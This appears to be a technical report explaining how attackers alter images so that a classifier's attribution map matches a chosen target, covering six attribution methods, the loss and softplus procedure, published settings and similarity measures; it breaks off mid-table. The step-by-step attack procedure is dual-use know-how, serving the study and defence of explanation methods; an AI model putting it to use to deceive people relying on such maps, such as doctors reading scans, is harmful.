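# Targeted manipulation of saliency maps: changing an image so that a network gives an explanation chosen by an attacker

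## What does it mean for an attacker to choose a network's explanation?

An attribution map, also called a saliency map, heatmap or explanation map, scores each pixel of an image by its importance to a neural network's output. Developers use these maps to look for faults in image classifiers, and a doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led a classifier to report a disease. But an attacker can compute a small change to an image that makes its map resemble one chosen beforehand, while barely changing the classifier's output.

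Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, demonstrated this on a photograph of a dog. They computed the attribution map for a photograph of a cat, then altered the pixels of the dog photograph, by amounts a viewer can hardly perceive, until its map closely matched the cat's. The network was VGG-16, a 2014 image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It gave the altered photograph the same class as before, with nearly the same probabilities.

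### The classifier and its map

An image classifier is a function $g$. Its input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, the values of the image's pixels in each colour channel. Its output is a list of $K$ numbers, one for each class it can assign. A neural network computes this output in layers. Each unit in a layer, or neuron, takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer and applies a non-linear function to it. In the networks that Dombrowski and colleagues attacked, this function is the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged. The weights are fixed after training, so the output then depends only on the image.

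The last layer produces raw class scores, the logits. A function called softmax then turns the logits $y_1,\dots,y_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{y_c}}{\sum_{j} e^{y_j}}$$

The network predicts the class with the highest score. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) stress in *DiffGradCAM* that the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, $p_1 = 1/(1+e^{-(y_1-y_2)})$, so adding five to both logits changes neither probability. An attacker who keeps all the logits constant therefore also keeps the probabilities constant, but the logits can change without changing the probabilities. When Dombrowski and colleagues extended their attack to other networks, they kept the logits nearly constant, which is the stricter requirement.

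An attribution method $h$ takes the image and returns one score for each of its $d$ input values. A colour image has three values per pixel, so researchers have to merge the three scores into one before drawing the map. Dombrowski and colleagues add up the absolute values across the channels, and other researchers take the largest. Each attribution method uses a different formula for "importance", and two methods can give quite different maps for the same image and network. An attacker therefore targets a particular method.

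### The six methods in the 2019 experiments

In the formulas for the first three methods, $g$ is the score of the predicted class alone, so that there is a single number to explain.

The gradient map is the oldest and plainest:

$$h(x) = \frac{\partial g}{\partial x}(x)$$

Each pixel's score is the rate at which the class score changes when that pixel changes very slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivate this definition with a linear classifier, whose score is $w^{\top}x + b$, so the size of each weight in $w$ measures how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but near any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient. One backward pass through the network, as used in training, computes the whole map. Simonyan and colleagues differentiate the logit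 rather than the probability because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall, a reason they give for a related technique in the same paper.

Gradient × input multiplies each gradient value by the pixel value itself, where $\odot$ means element-by-element multiplication:

$$h(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial g}{\partial x}(x)$$

For a linear model without a constant term this gives exactly what each pixel adds to the score.

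Gradient and gradient × input maps can both give zero importance to an input that affects the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) illustrate this in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with a one-input network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. Its output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$, the gradient and gradient × input are both zero, even though increasing the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

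Their remedy is integrated gradients. It starts from a baseline image $\bar{x}$, usually a black one, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real image:

$$h(x) = (x-\bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g\big(\bar{x}+t(x-\bar{x})\big)}{\partial x}\,dt$$

Each pixel's score is its distance from the baseline times the average gradient along the path from the baseline to the image. In the one-input example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the full rise in the output. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over a number of steps replaces the integral, and Dombrowski and colleagues used 30 steps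 and a baseline of zero. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) builds on the method, with the same baseline and completeness property.

Guided backpropagation, which goes back to Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, computes the gradient with one change at the ReLUs. Write $x_i$ for the value that entered a ReLU on the forward pass, and $R_i$ for the value that arrives at it on the way back. The ReLU then hands on

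$$R_i' = \mathbf{1}[x_i > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[R_i > 0]\;R_i$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The map is a gradient from which every negative value has been struck out at each ReLU on the way back. The ordinary gradient applies only the check on $x_i$. An earlier technique, the deconvolutional network, applies only the check on $R_i$, and *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes guided backpropagation as the combination of the two.

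Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, drops the gradient and shares out credit instead. The predicted class starts with a relevance of 1 and all other classes with 0. Each neuron then divides its relevance among the neurons that fed it. Dombrowski and colleagues use a version called the $z^+$ rule:

$$R_i^{l} = \sum_j \frac{x_i^{l}\,(W^{l})^{+}_{ji}}{\sum_{m} x_{m}^{l}\,(W^{l})^{+}_{jm}}\;R_j^{l+1}$$

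Here $x_i^{l}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in layer $l$, and $(W^{l})^{+}$ keeps the positive weights and sets the negative ones to zero. A neuron receives relevance in proportion to how much it helped activate the neurons above it. Suppose three neurons with activations 2, 1 and 3 feed a neuron through weights of 0.5, 1 and −1. Their positive contributions are 1, 1 and 0, so the first two each get half of the relevance and the third gets none. The fractions always add up to one, so the total relevance is the same in every layer. A slightly different rule applies at the pixels, to account for the lower and upper limits on their values.

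The general idea behind such rules comes from *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015), which replaces an intractable expansion of the whole network with a simple one for each neuron. The restriction to positive weights matters because, with all weights in the formula, LRP on a network of ReLUs and max-pooling layers reduces to gradient × input, as Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) point out in *Learning how to explain neural networks*.

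Kindermans and colleagues also devised the sixth method, PatternAttribution. They object to the gradient because weights both pick up the signal and cancel whatever obscures it. For example, data might have two coordinates, $x = (1,0)\,y + (1,1)\,\epsilon$, where $y$ is the quantity to recover and $\epsilon$ is a disturbance, or distractor. The weights $w=(1,-1)$ recover $y$ perfectly, because the subtraction removes $\epsilon$. A gradient map would show both coordinates as equally important, even though the second contains no information about $y$ and is used only to cancel the disturbance.

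PatternAttribution learns from data, for each neuron, the direction in which the input really varies with the output. This direction is the pattern, $a$. For a linear estimate of the signal it equals the covariance of $x$ and $y$ divided by the variance of $y$, which in the example (with $\epsilon$ independent of $y$) comes to $(1,0)$. The method then runs ordinary backpropagation with each weight matrix multiplied, element by element, by the matrix of learned patterns $A^{l}$:

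$$W^{l} \;\longrightarrow\; W^{l}\odot A^{l}$$

A pixel scores highly if it carries the signal and the network uses it. In the example, $w \odot a = (1,0)$, so the second coordinate scores zero.

Three more methods come up often in this literature. DeepLIFT resembles LRP but distributes relevance according to how much each neuron's activation differs from its activation on a reference input. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, weights each map by the average gradient of the class logit with respect to that map, sums them into a coarse map, and keeps only the positive values. SmoothGrad adds random noise to copies of the image, typically 10 to 50, and averages their gradient maps.

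### What the attacker has to achieve

Let $x$ be the original image, $x_{adv}$ the manipulated image and $h^t$ the target map. Dombrowski and colleagues set three conditions:

- The network's output stays approximately constant: $g(x_{adv}) \approx g(x)$.
- The attribution map is close to the target map: $h(x_{adv}) \approx h^t$.
- The change to the image is small: $\|x_{adv}-x\| \ll 1$, and therefore not perceptible.

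The condition on the output applies to $g$, the whole list of class scores. An easier condition would require only that the predicted class stay the same, which would allow the "dog" score of a dog photograph to fall from 95% to 55%. The condition on the size of the change is looser, because it sets no numerical limit and "not perceptible" is a judgement about human viewers.

The attacker changes neither the network nor the attribution method, so the map for the manipulated image is the correct result of applying the formula to that image. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) make this point about their own, earlier attack in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. A gradient map measures the network's sensitivity at one input, and it does so correctly both before and after the image is changed. They attribute the problem to the network, whose sensitivities differ so much between two images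 that look alike. On this view, the attacker finds a nearby image for which the chosen explanation is the method's correct output. This is a fair defence of the formula, but it is less help to a doctor who wants to know about the disease in a scan and would hardly expect the answer to depend on invisible differences between pixels.

It may seem odd that a map can change completely while the output stands still. The output is a value and the gradient is a slope, and a function can keep its value while its slope turns. For a smooth network, a small change $\delta$ to the image changes the gradient by about

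$$\nabla g(x+\delta)-\nabla g(x) \approx H\delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. A linear classifier has $H=0$: its gradient map is the same for every image, and no attacker can move it. Some non-linearity is necessary, and deep networks have plenty.

An attacker also benefits from a large number of pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues show this in the simplest non-linear case, a single weighted sum passed through a curve. If every pixel moves by a tiny amount $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the effects add up, and the relative change in the scores grows with the number of inputs. However, this model's gradient always points along $w$, so an attacker can scale the map up or down but cannot change its pattern, and the change that disturbs the map most also disturbs the prediction most. For deeper networks, Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between the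 most damaging direction for the map and the most damaging direction for the prediction on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They concluded that the two kinds of fragility can be orthogonal, which gives an attacker room to change the map while leaving the prediction alone.

### How this differs from related attacks

An ordinary adversarial example is an image with a small change that makes the classifier give the wrong class. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, put the two attacks side by side, and in the notation used here the contrast is

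$$\text{ordinary adversarial example:}\quad g(x_{adv}) \neq g(x)$$

$$\text{attack on the explanation:}\quad g(x_{adv}) \approx g(x),\quad h(x_{adv}) \neq h(x)$$

An attack on the explanation differs from an attack on the label because it must keep the network's output constant, which also makes it harder to notice. Someone who checks a classifier's labels might catch a dog labeled as a toaster, but they would find no wrong label on the dog photograph with the cat's map.

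Many attacks are untargeted, meaning that they aim only to make the map different. Ghorbani and colleagues search for the change to the image that makes the new map as dissimilar as possible from the old one, while keeping the predicted class the same and changing no pixel by more than a fixed amount. One version of their attack lowers the scores of the pixels that were originally most important. Another moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible from its original position. In both versions, the attacker chooses what the map stops showing but not what it shows instead.

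The condition that the map be close to $h^t$ makes this a targeted attack, which is much harder than just changing the map. A map can change even without an attacker. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly moved every pixel up or down by 8 units, the largest change allowed in their main examples, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. An untargeted attack does far more damage than random noise, but a scrambled map on its own is weak evidence of intent. A map that matches a chosen target, such as the map of a particular cat, is stronger evidence because random noise will not produce it.

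One attack by Ghorbani and colleagues, which they call targeted, lies between the two kinds. It raises the total score inside a region that the attacker chooses. In a photograph of a trailer truck, they moved the focus of the map to a cloud above the truck, and the classifier still reported a trailer truck. Dombrowski and colleagues describe the earlier results as untargeted, with an "unstructured change" in the map. That description fits most of those results but understates the attacker's control in the cloud example. Choosing a region still gives less control than choosing a whole map, because it leaves the pattern inside and outside the region open, whereas a target map specifies a score for every pixel. In the rest of this report, a targeted attack means one that aims at a whole target map.

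Model tampering achieves a similar result by changing the network's weights instead of the images. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) retrained standard networks so that their maps highlighted, for example, the frame of the picture regardless of what the picture showed. This lowered accuracy on ImageNet by about 2 percentage points. Piland and colleagues used a refined version of this method in 2025 to test new variants of Grad-CAM. Tampering corrupts the explanation of every image the network handles, but it requires control over the network, whereas a manipulated image works on an unmodified one.

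## How is the image changed so that the map matches the target?

An attacker produces a manipulated image in much the same way that a developer trains a network. Training starts from a loss, a single number that falls as the result improves, and lowers it by many small adjustments to the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the attacker adjusts the pixels. Dombrowski and colleagues use this loss:

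$$\mathcal{L}(x_{adv}) = \|h(x_{adv})-h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x_{adv})-g(x)\|^2$$

The map term, on the left, is the sum of the squared pixel-by-pixel differences between the current map and the target map. The output term is the same kind of sum for the class scores of the manipulated and original images. The positive number $\gamma$ sets the weight of the output term relative to the map term.

The earlier attack by Ghorbani and colleagues did not penalise changes in the network's output and required only that the predicted class stay the same. In the published version of their paper, Dombrowski and colleagues object that this often changes the class scores considerably, so the new map might faithfully reflect the changed output. But Ghorbani and colleagues report no significant change in the network's confidence, so the objection may matter little for their examples. Penalising changes in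 output still removes most of the doubt about whether the map changed because the output did.

The loss contains no term for the size of the change to the image. Ghorbani and colleagues enforce their limit on how much each pixel can change by clipping the image after each step. Dombrowski and colleagues keep the change small by starting from the original image and taking a limited number of small steps, then measure how similar the two images are.

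### The procedure

1. The attacker chooses an image $x$ and records the network's output $g(x)$.
2. The attacker chooses a target map $h^t$, such as the cat's, computed with the same attribution method.
3. The attacker makes a copy of the network in which a smooth function, softplus, replaces every ReLU.
4. Starting with $x_{adv}=x$, the attacker computes the copy's map and output for $x_{adv}$, and from these the loss.
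5. The attacker computes how the loss changes with each pixel and moves all the pixels a little in the direction that lowers it. In the plainest form of gradient descent, the new image is $x_{adv}-\eta\nabla\mathcal{L}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.
6. The attacker clamps the image, which means moving any pixel value that has left the permitted range back to the nearest limit.
7. The attacker repeats steps 4 to 6 several hundred or several thousand times, usually making the softplus sharper along the way.
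8. The attacker gives the final image to the original ReLU network and computes its map there.

Clamping keeps $x_{adv}$ a valid image. A reviewer of the paper by Dombrowski and colleagues asked why they clamp at every step rather than every few steps. One advantage is that progress in the descent never depends on impossible pixel values, such as negative brightness, that a later clamp would remove.

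Step 5 is the difficult one. For the gradient map, the derivative of the loss is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = 2H\,\big(h(x_{adv})-h^t\big) + 2\gamma\,J^{\top}\big(g(x_{adv})-g(x)\big)$$

where $J$ holds the first derivatives of all the class scores and $H$ holds the second derivatives of the score that the map explains. The map is already a derivative, so finding out how it responds to the pixels means differentiating the network twice.

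A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input for VGG-16, has 150,528 input values, so $H$ has more than 22 billion entries. The attacker can avoid computing them all, because the attack only needs the product of $H$ with one vector. The standard method, described in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020), is to multiply the gradient by a fixed vector $v$ to get a single number, then differentiate that number with one extra backward pass. The paper uses random vectors to train networks with steadier maps, but an attacker can set $v$ to the current mismatch, $h(x_{adv})-h^t$, and get the whole map term from that pass.

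All of this requires an attribution method that the attacker can differentiate, as another reviewer pointed out. Without gradients, the attacker has to use slower search methods.

### Why the descent stalls on a ReLU network

A ReLU has slope 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive inputs, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at zero, where it is undefined. A network of weighted sums and ReLUs therefore divides the space of possible images into regions. Within a region, each ReLU stays either on or off, every logit is a linear function of the pixels, and the gradient map is constant. $H$ is therefore zero, so the map term's gradient is also zero and gradient descent cannot use it to move the map toward the target.

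*Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) describes the same obstacle for a map of the class probability, where the claim that $H$ vanishes is slightly too strong. Softmax is curved, so the gradient of a probability can vary within a region. But it can vary only if the probabilities do, and the attacker is trying to keep them constant.

A network with two pixels and one ReLU is enough to show the problem:

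$$g(x) = x_2 + \mathrm{relu}(x_1-x_2)$$

If $x_1$ is larger, the ReLU passes on the difference and the output is $x_1$. If $x_2$ is larger, the ReLU gives zero and the output is $x_2$. The network thus returns the value of the brighter pixel, and its gradient map is $(1,0)$ when pixel 1 is brighter and $(0,1)$ when pixel 2 is. (The example ignores the limits on pixel values.)

Suppose the original image is $(1.01, 1.00)$, with output 1.01 and map $(1,0)$, and the attacker's target map is $(0,1)$. The image $(1.00, 1.01)$ has exactly the target map and the same output, 1.01, and each pixel differs from the original by only 0.01.

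Gradient descent on the ReLU network will never get from the original image to one whose map matches the target. At the original image, the map term is $(1-0)^2+(0-1)^2=2$. It is also 2 at every other image in which pixel 1 is brighter, and it drops to 0 as soon as pixel 2 becomes brighter. Its gradient at the original image is therefore zero and doesn't show how to change the pixels. The output term's gradient is also zero there, because the output has not changed yet and the term is at its minimum. With both gradients zero, every step of gradient descent has length zero.

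### What happens at a kink

The two-pixel network also shows why such a small change can work. At the original image, the ReLU adds 0.01 to the output and $(1,-1)$ to the map, which turns the $(0,1)$ that comes from $x_2$ alone into $(1,0)$. Switching the ReLU off removes $(1,-1)$ from the map but lowers the output by only 0.01, and brightening pixel 2 by 0.01 offsets that loss.

The same is true of larger networks. As a ReLU's positive input approaches zero, its contribution to the output also approaches zero, but its contribution to the gradient doesn't shrink. By pushing a ReLU's input from just one side of zero to the other, an attacker can add or remove its contribution to the map while barely changing the output.

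The example can also be drawn on a plane whose axes are the two pixel values. The line along which the output is 1.01 runs vertically at $x_1=1.01$ where pixel 1 is brighter and horizontally at $x_2=1.01$ where pixel 2 is brighter. The two parts meet at a right angle at $(1.01,1.01)$. The gradient is always perpendicular to a line of constant output, so it turns by 90 degrees at this corner. An attacker can follow the line up to the corner and then left to $(1.00,1.01)$, keeping the output at exactly 1.01. The straight route is shorter, but along it the output dips to 1.005 and recovers. Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate the fragility of saliency maps with a similar picture, in which a small step past a bend in a network's contour lines turns the gradient from horizontal to vertical.

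A small change $\delta$ alters a smooth network's gradient by about $H\delta$. In a ReLU network, $H$ is zero almost everywhere, but the map can still change because all the network's curvature is at its kinks. In their 2020 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues treat the second derivative of the ReLU as a Dirac delta, an infinitely narrow spike with an area of one. Adding up $H$ along a path then gives zero inside each region and a jump wherever the path crosses a kink.

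They check this on a network with two inputs and two ReLUs:

$$g(x)=\mathrm{relu}(w^{(1)\top}x)+\mathrm{relu}(w^{(2)\top}x),\qquad w^{(1)}=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1),\quad w^{(2)}=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,-1)$$

The path keeps the output constant and starts where only the ReLU with weights $w^{(2)}$ is on, so the map there is $w^{(2)}$. At the first kink, the other ReLU, with weights $w^{(1)}$, switches on and the map becomes $w^{(1)}+w^{(2)}$. At the next kink, the original ReLU switches off and the map becomes $w^{(1)}$. The map doesn't change between kinks. The same approach also gives a bound on how far a map can move, which matters mainly for defences.

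*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, also attributes these attacks to the piecewise-linear geometry of ReLU networks. Its further claim that the change in the map can be made arbitrarily large cannot be right for the gradient map of a fixed network's logit, because such a network has a finite number of linear regions and so a finite number of gradient maps (two, in the case of the two-pixel network).

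In the image classifier VGG-16, the first layer alone applies a ReLU at about 3.2 million places (64 feature maps of 224 by 224 values), and each one that switches on or off adds something to the gradient map or takes something away. The attacker has to find a small change to the image that switches the right combination, and for some targets no such change exists.

### The softplus copy

To give the descent a slope to follow, Dombrowski and colleagues replace each ReLU during the search with

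$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big)$$

This function bends gradually where the ReLU has a kink. Its slope, $\sigma(\beta z)=1/(1+e^{-\beta z})$, rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and its second derivative is positive everywhere, peaking at $\beta/4$ when $z=0$. A larger $\beta$ makes the bend tighter and the copy closer to the original network.

In the two-pixel network, write $s=\sigma(\beta(x_1-x_2))$. The copy's gradient map is $(s,\,1-s)$, and with the target $(0,1)$ the map term is $2s^2$. At the original image with $\beta=100$, $\beta(x_1-x_2)$ equals 1, so the map is $(0.731, 0.269)$ instead of $(1,0)$. The map term now responds to the pixels:

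$$\frac{\partial\,(2s^2)}{\partial x_1} = 4\beta s^2(1-s)\approx 57.5,\qquad \frac{\partial\,(2s^2)}{\partial x_2}\approx -57.5$$

Descent therefore darkens pixel 1 and brightens pixel 2. Two steps with a learning rate of 0.0001, using the map term alone, are enough:

| Step | Image | Map on the softplus copy | Map on the ReLU network | Output of the ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.0100, 1.0000) | (0.731, 0.269) | (1, 0) | 1.0100 |
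| 1 | (1.0043, 1.0057) | (0.463, 0.537) | (0, 1) | 1.0057 |
| 2 | (0.9997, 1.0103) | (0.255, 0.745) | (0, 1) | 1.0103 |

The ReLU network's map flips after one step, when the copy's map is only about halfway to the target. After two steps, the output is within 0.0004 of its starting value. If the descent continued, the map term would keep increasing pixel 2, because $s$ never quite reaches zero. This would also raise the output, which the output term is there to prevent.

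With a smaller $\beta$, the descent can respond to kinks further from the image, but the copy resembles the real network less. At the original image, the slope of the map term with respect to $x_1$ is 57.5 for $\beta=100$. It falls to about 5.2 for $\beta=10$, where the bend is gentle, and to about 0.18 for $\beta=1000$, where the bend is so tight that the image lies almost outside it. If the pixels differ by 0.1 instead of 0.01, the slope is only about 0.02 for $\beta=100$, but 5.7 for $\beta=10$.

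Dombrowski and colleagues therefore begin with a small $\beta$ and raise it during the search:

$$\beta(t)=\beta_0\left(\frac{\beta_e}{\beta_0}\right)^{t/T}$$

Here $t$ is the current step, $T$ is the total number of steps, and $\beta$ rises from $\beta_0=10$ to $\beta_e=100$ by the same factor at every step, reaching about 32 halfway through. They found that this gives slightly better results than a fixed value, but say it is not essential. For DenseNet-121, a convolutional network from 2016, they had to use a range of 30 to 300, because at smaller values the copy's maps did not resemble those of the ReLU network.

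An image that produces the target map on the copy may fail to do so on the original ReLU network. If the attacker of the two-pixel network wanted the map $(0.5,0.5)$, the copy would give exactly that map at $x_1=x_2$, but the ReLU network only ever gives $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$. The final test therefore has to use the ReLU network, as Dombrowski and colleagues do for their manipulated images.

Ghorbani and colleagues had already replaced the ReLU with softplus to compute the gradient before 2019, as they note in a footnote to their algorithm, and they too tested the results on the ReLU network. Their steps are cruder because they use only the sign of the gradient. Each of the 300 steps moves every pixel up or down by 0.5 units. The attacker then keeps the image whose map has changed the most, considering only images that still have the original label. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* smooths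 less of the network. It replaces only the ReLU's step-shaped gradient in the backward pass, using a close approximation whose slope is never zero.

People who tamper with models face the same obstacle, because they need to know how the map responds to the weights. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) replaces ReLU with softplus during tampering, then restores the ReLU before measuring the outcome. It names GELU and SiLU, which are also smooth, as alternatives to softplus. *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* (2021) trains its networks with softplus and runs both the attacks and the defence on them, so its results don't show how a ReLU network would fare.

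### Maps that change between kinks

The second derivative of the network's output determines how the gradient map changes when the image changes. The same applies to guided backpropagation and PatternAttribution, because their maps depend on the image only through which ReLUs are on and which values they block.

Gradient × input is a partial exception. Its scores contain the pixel values themselves, so they vary a little within a region:

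$$\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}\,\delta_{ij} + x_i H_{ij}$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. With $H=0$, a pixel can still change its own score through its own brightness, but invisible changes in brightness will not turn a dog's map into a cat's. Integrated gradients, computed as a sum of 30 gradients, behaves in the same way, because each of the 30 is constant within its region.

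LRP differs more fundamentally because its shares depend on the neurons' activations, which vary continuously with the image whether or not any ReLU switches. In the earlier example of the $z^+$ rule, the neurons with activations of 2 and 1 each received half of the relevance. If the activation of 2 rises to 2.2, their contributions become 1.1 and 1, and the shares shift to about 52% and 48%. So the descent has a slope to follow even inside a region. Dombrowski and colleagues found that raising $\beta$ brought no speed-up for LRP, and they used the rising schedule for every method except LRP. They attribute this to the fact that the LRP rules do not explicitly depend on the second derivative of the ReLU.

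### The published settings

For VGG-16 on ImageNet, Dombrowski and colleagues used these settings:

| Attribution method | Steps | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1,500 | 0.001 |
| Gradient × input | 1,500 | 0.001 |
| Integrated gradients | 500 | 0.005 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1,500 | 0.001 |
| LRP | 1,500 | 0.0002 |
| PatternAttribution | 1,500 | 0.002 |

The main text of the paper is less exact about the number of steps. The preprint gives it as a few thousand and the published version as a few hundred. Integrated gradients needs the fewest steps but the most computation per step, because each map requires 30 gradients.

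For all six methods, they multiply the map term by $10^{11}$ and the output term by $10^{6}$. This looks as if the output hardly counts, but the two quantities have very different scales. They normalise each map so that its scores add up to one. Spread over about 50,000 pixels, the average score is about $2\times10^{-5}$, and squared differences between two maps are typically somewhere near $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-9}$. The weight of $10^{11}$ brings their mean up to between 10 and 100. If the probabilities of the 1,000 ImageNet classes shift by a total distance of 0.1, their mean squared change is $10^{-5}$, and the weight of $10^{6}$ brings this to 10. The two terms are then of comparable size. (The supplement describes the weight of $10^6$ as applying to the error between the images. This conflicts with the loss in the main text, which penalises the change in output.)

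The settings for other networks and data fit this reading. Dombrowski and colleagues lowered the output weight from $10^6$ to 10 when they held the logits constant instead of the probabilities, presumably because logits range much more widely. With that weight, manipulating the gradient map took 1,500 steps on VGG-16, 2,000 on ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, and 4,000 on AlexNet. For LRP on CIFAR-10, whose images have only 1,024 pixels and therefore much larger scores per pixel, they used weights of $10^7$ and $10^2$.

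In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) reused the procedure with small changes. They extended the published code to LRP-γ, a variant of LRP that favours positive weights without discarding the negative ones. They manipulated 50 photographs of Tibetan terriers on VGG-16, took each target map from a random image of another class, and applied the output term to the probabilities. They also rescaled each target map to have the same total score as the original map, because LRP ties total relevance to the class score and a target with a different total would conflict with the output term. The manipulated maps still resembled their targets under this constraint.

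## How is a match between two maps measured?

When the search ends, the attacker has to judge whether the final image's map matches the target. Three comparisons matter here, and papers often run them together:

- Closeness to the target compares $h(x_{adv})$ with $h^t$.
- Distance from the original map compares $h(x_{adv})$ with $h(x)$.
- Visibility concerns the difference between the images $x_{adv}$ and $x$.

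Most of the scores that Ghorbani and colleagues report measure distance from the original map. These scores suit attacks without a target map, but they cannot show that a targeted attack has worked. A map can move far from the original without getting closer to the target, for instance by turning into noise.

The reverse mistake is to assume that a map that stays away from the target has stayed near the original. In *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, Rieger and Hansen (2020) average the maps of several attribution methods and conclude that the averaged map largely keeps its original form under attack. But their main scores measure closeness to the target, and the evidence that the original survives a targeted attack comes from example pictures.

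A large distance from the original map is hard to interpret on its own. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) argues that common robustness scores fail to separate weaknesses of the attribution method from weaknesses of the network, because a correct explanation of a poorly trained network may also change sharply.

### Four measures of similarity

Let $a$ and $b$ be two maps with $N$ pixels each. The mean squared error, or MSE, is the average squared difference between scores at the same position:

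$$\mathrm{MSE}(a,b)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(a_i-b_i)^2$$

The MSE is zero for identical maps and has no fixed upper limit. Apart from the division by $N$, it equals the map term in the attacker's loss, so a low MSE is mainly evidence that gradient descent reduced that term, whereas the other measures are more independent checks.

The Pearson correlation coefficient, or PCC, compares the patterns of the two maps regardless of their overall brightness and contrast:

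$$\rho(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}$$

Here $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the mean scores. The result is 1 for the same pattern, 0 for unrelated patterns and −1 for reversed ones.

The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares small windows of the two maps and averages the results. Within each window it combines the means $\mu$, the variances $\sigma^2$ and the covariance $\sigma_{ab}$:

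$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+C_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+C_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2)}$$

The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by numbers close to zero. Dombrowski and colleagues use MSE, PCC and SSIM. They give the range of PCC and SSIM as 0 to 1, but both can be negative.

Top-10% overlap is the share of pixels in one map's highest-scoring tenth that are also in the other map's highest-scoring tenth. In a map of 224 by 224 pixels, that tenth is about 5,000 pixels. Two unrelated maps overlap by 10% on average, so an overlap of 10%, rather than zero, means no match.

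All four measures compare scores at fixed positions, so small shifts worsen the results sharply. For example, the target map for a strip of ten pixels might put the whole score of 1 on the fourth pixel. A map with that score on the fifth pixel looks almost the same, but its top-10% overlap with the target is zero, its PCC is −0.11 and its MSE is 0.2. A blank map with 0.1 everywhere has an MSE of 0.09, which makes it the better match by that measure.

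Each measure also has limitations. PCC can be high even when one map has much stronger contrast than the other. Top-10% overlap doesn't reflect the order of pixels within the top tenth or any values outside it. It is also sensitive to fine-grained noise. In the test by Ghorbani and colleagues, random noise displaced most of the top 1,000 pixels but left the overall shape of the map much the same.

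SSIM can also fail on maps whose scores add up to one. Its formula includes two constants, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for values between 0 and 1. The scores in such maps are so small that these constants would outweigh them, and almost any two maps would get an SSIM close to 1. Researchers therefore have to rescale the maps first or reduce the constants.

None of the measures can recover information that researchers discard before comparing the maps. For example, adding up absolute values across the colour channels can make a pixel that raises the class score look the same as one that lowers it.

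Other papers use rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels rather than their scores. Ghorbani and colleagues use Spearman's version. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) uses Kendall's, which counts the pairs of pixels that both maps put in the same order. Both versions give each of the thousands of nearly blank pixels as much influence as one of the few bright ones. The 2024 paper also uses cosine similarity, which resembles PCC but does not subtract the means. Since the maps in these attacks usually have no negative scores, even unrelated maps get a high cosine similarity. For example, it is 0.5 for two uncorrelated maps that each have a standard deviation equal to their mean.

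### Why an error of $10^{-9}$ is not small

Published MSEs for these attacks are often around $10^{-9}$, which makes the match look closer than it is because the scores themselves are small. In a map that adds up to one, the mean score is only about $2\times10^{-5}$, which is why the map term carries such a large weight in the loss. An MSE of $10^{-9}$ corresponds to a typical difference at each pixel of about $3.2\times10^{-5}$, or 1.6 times the mean score.

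How bad such an error is depends on how unevenly the attribution method spreads its scores. Two maps that each add up to one have the same mean. If they also have the same standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\mathrm{MSE}=2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

The table applies this formula to a method with fairly even maps and to one that concentrates its scores on fewer pixels.

| Standard deviation of the scores | MSE of two uncorrelated maps | MSE at a PCC of 0.8 | PCC at an MSE of $10^{-9}$ |
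|---|---|---|---|
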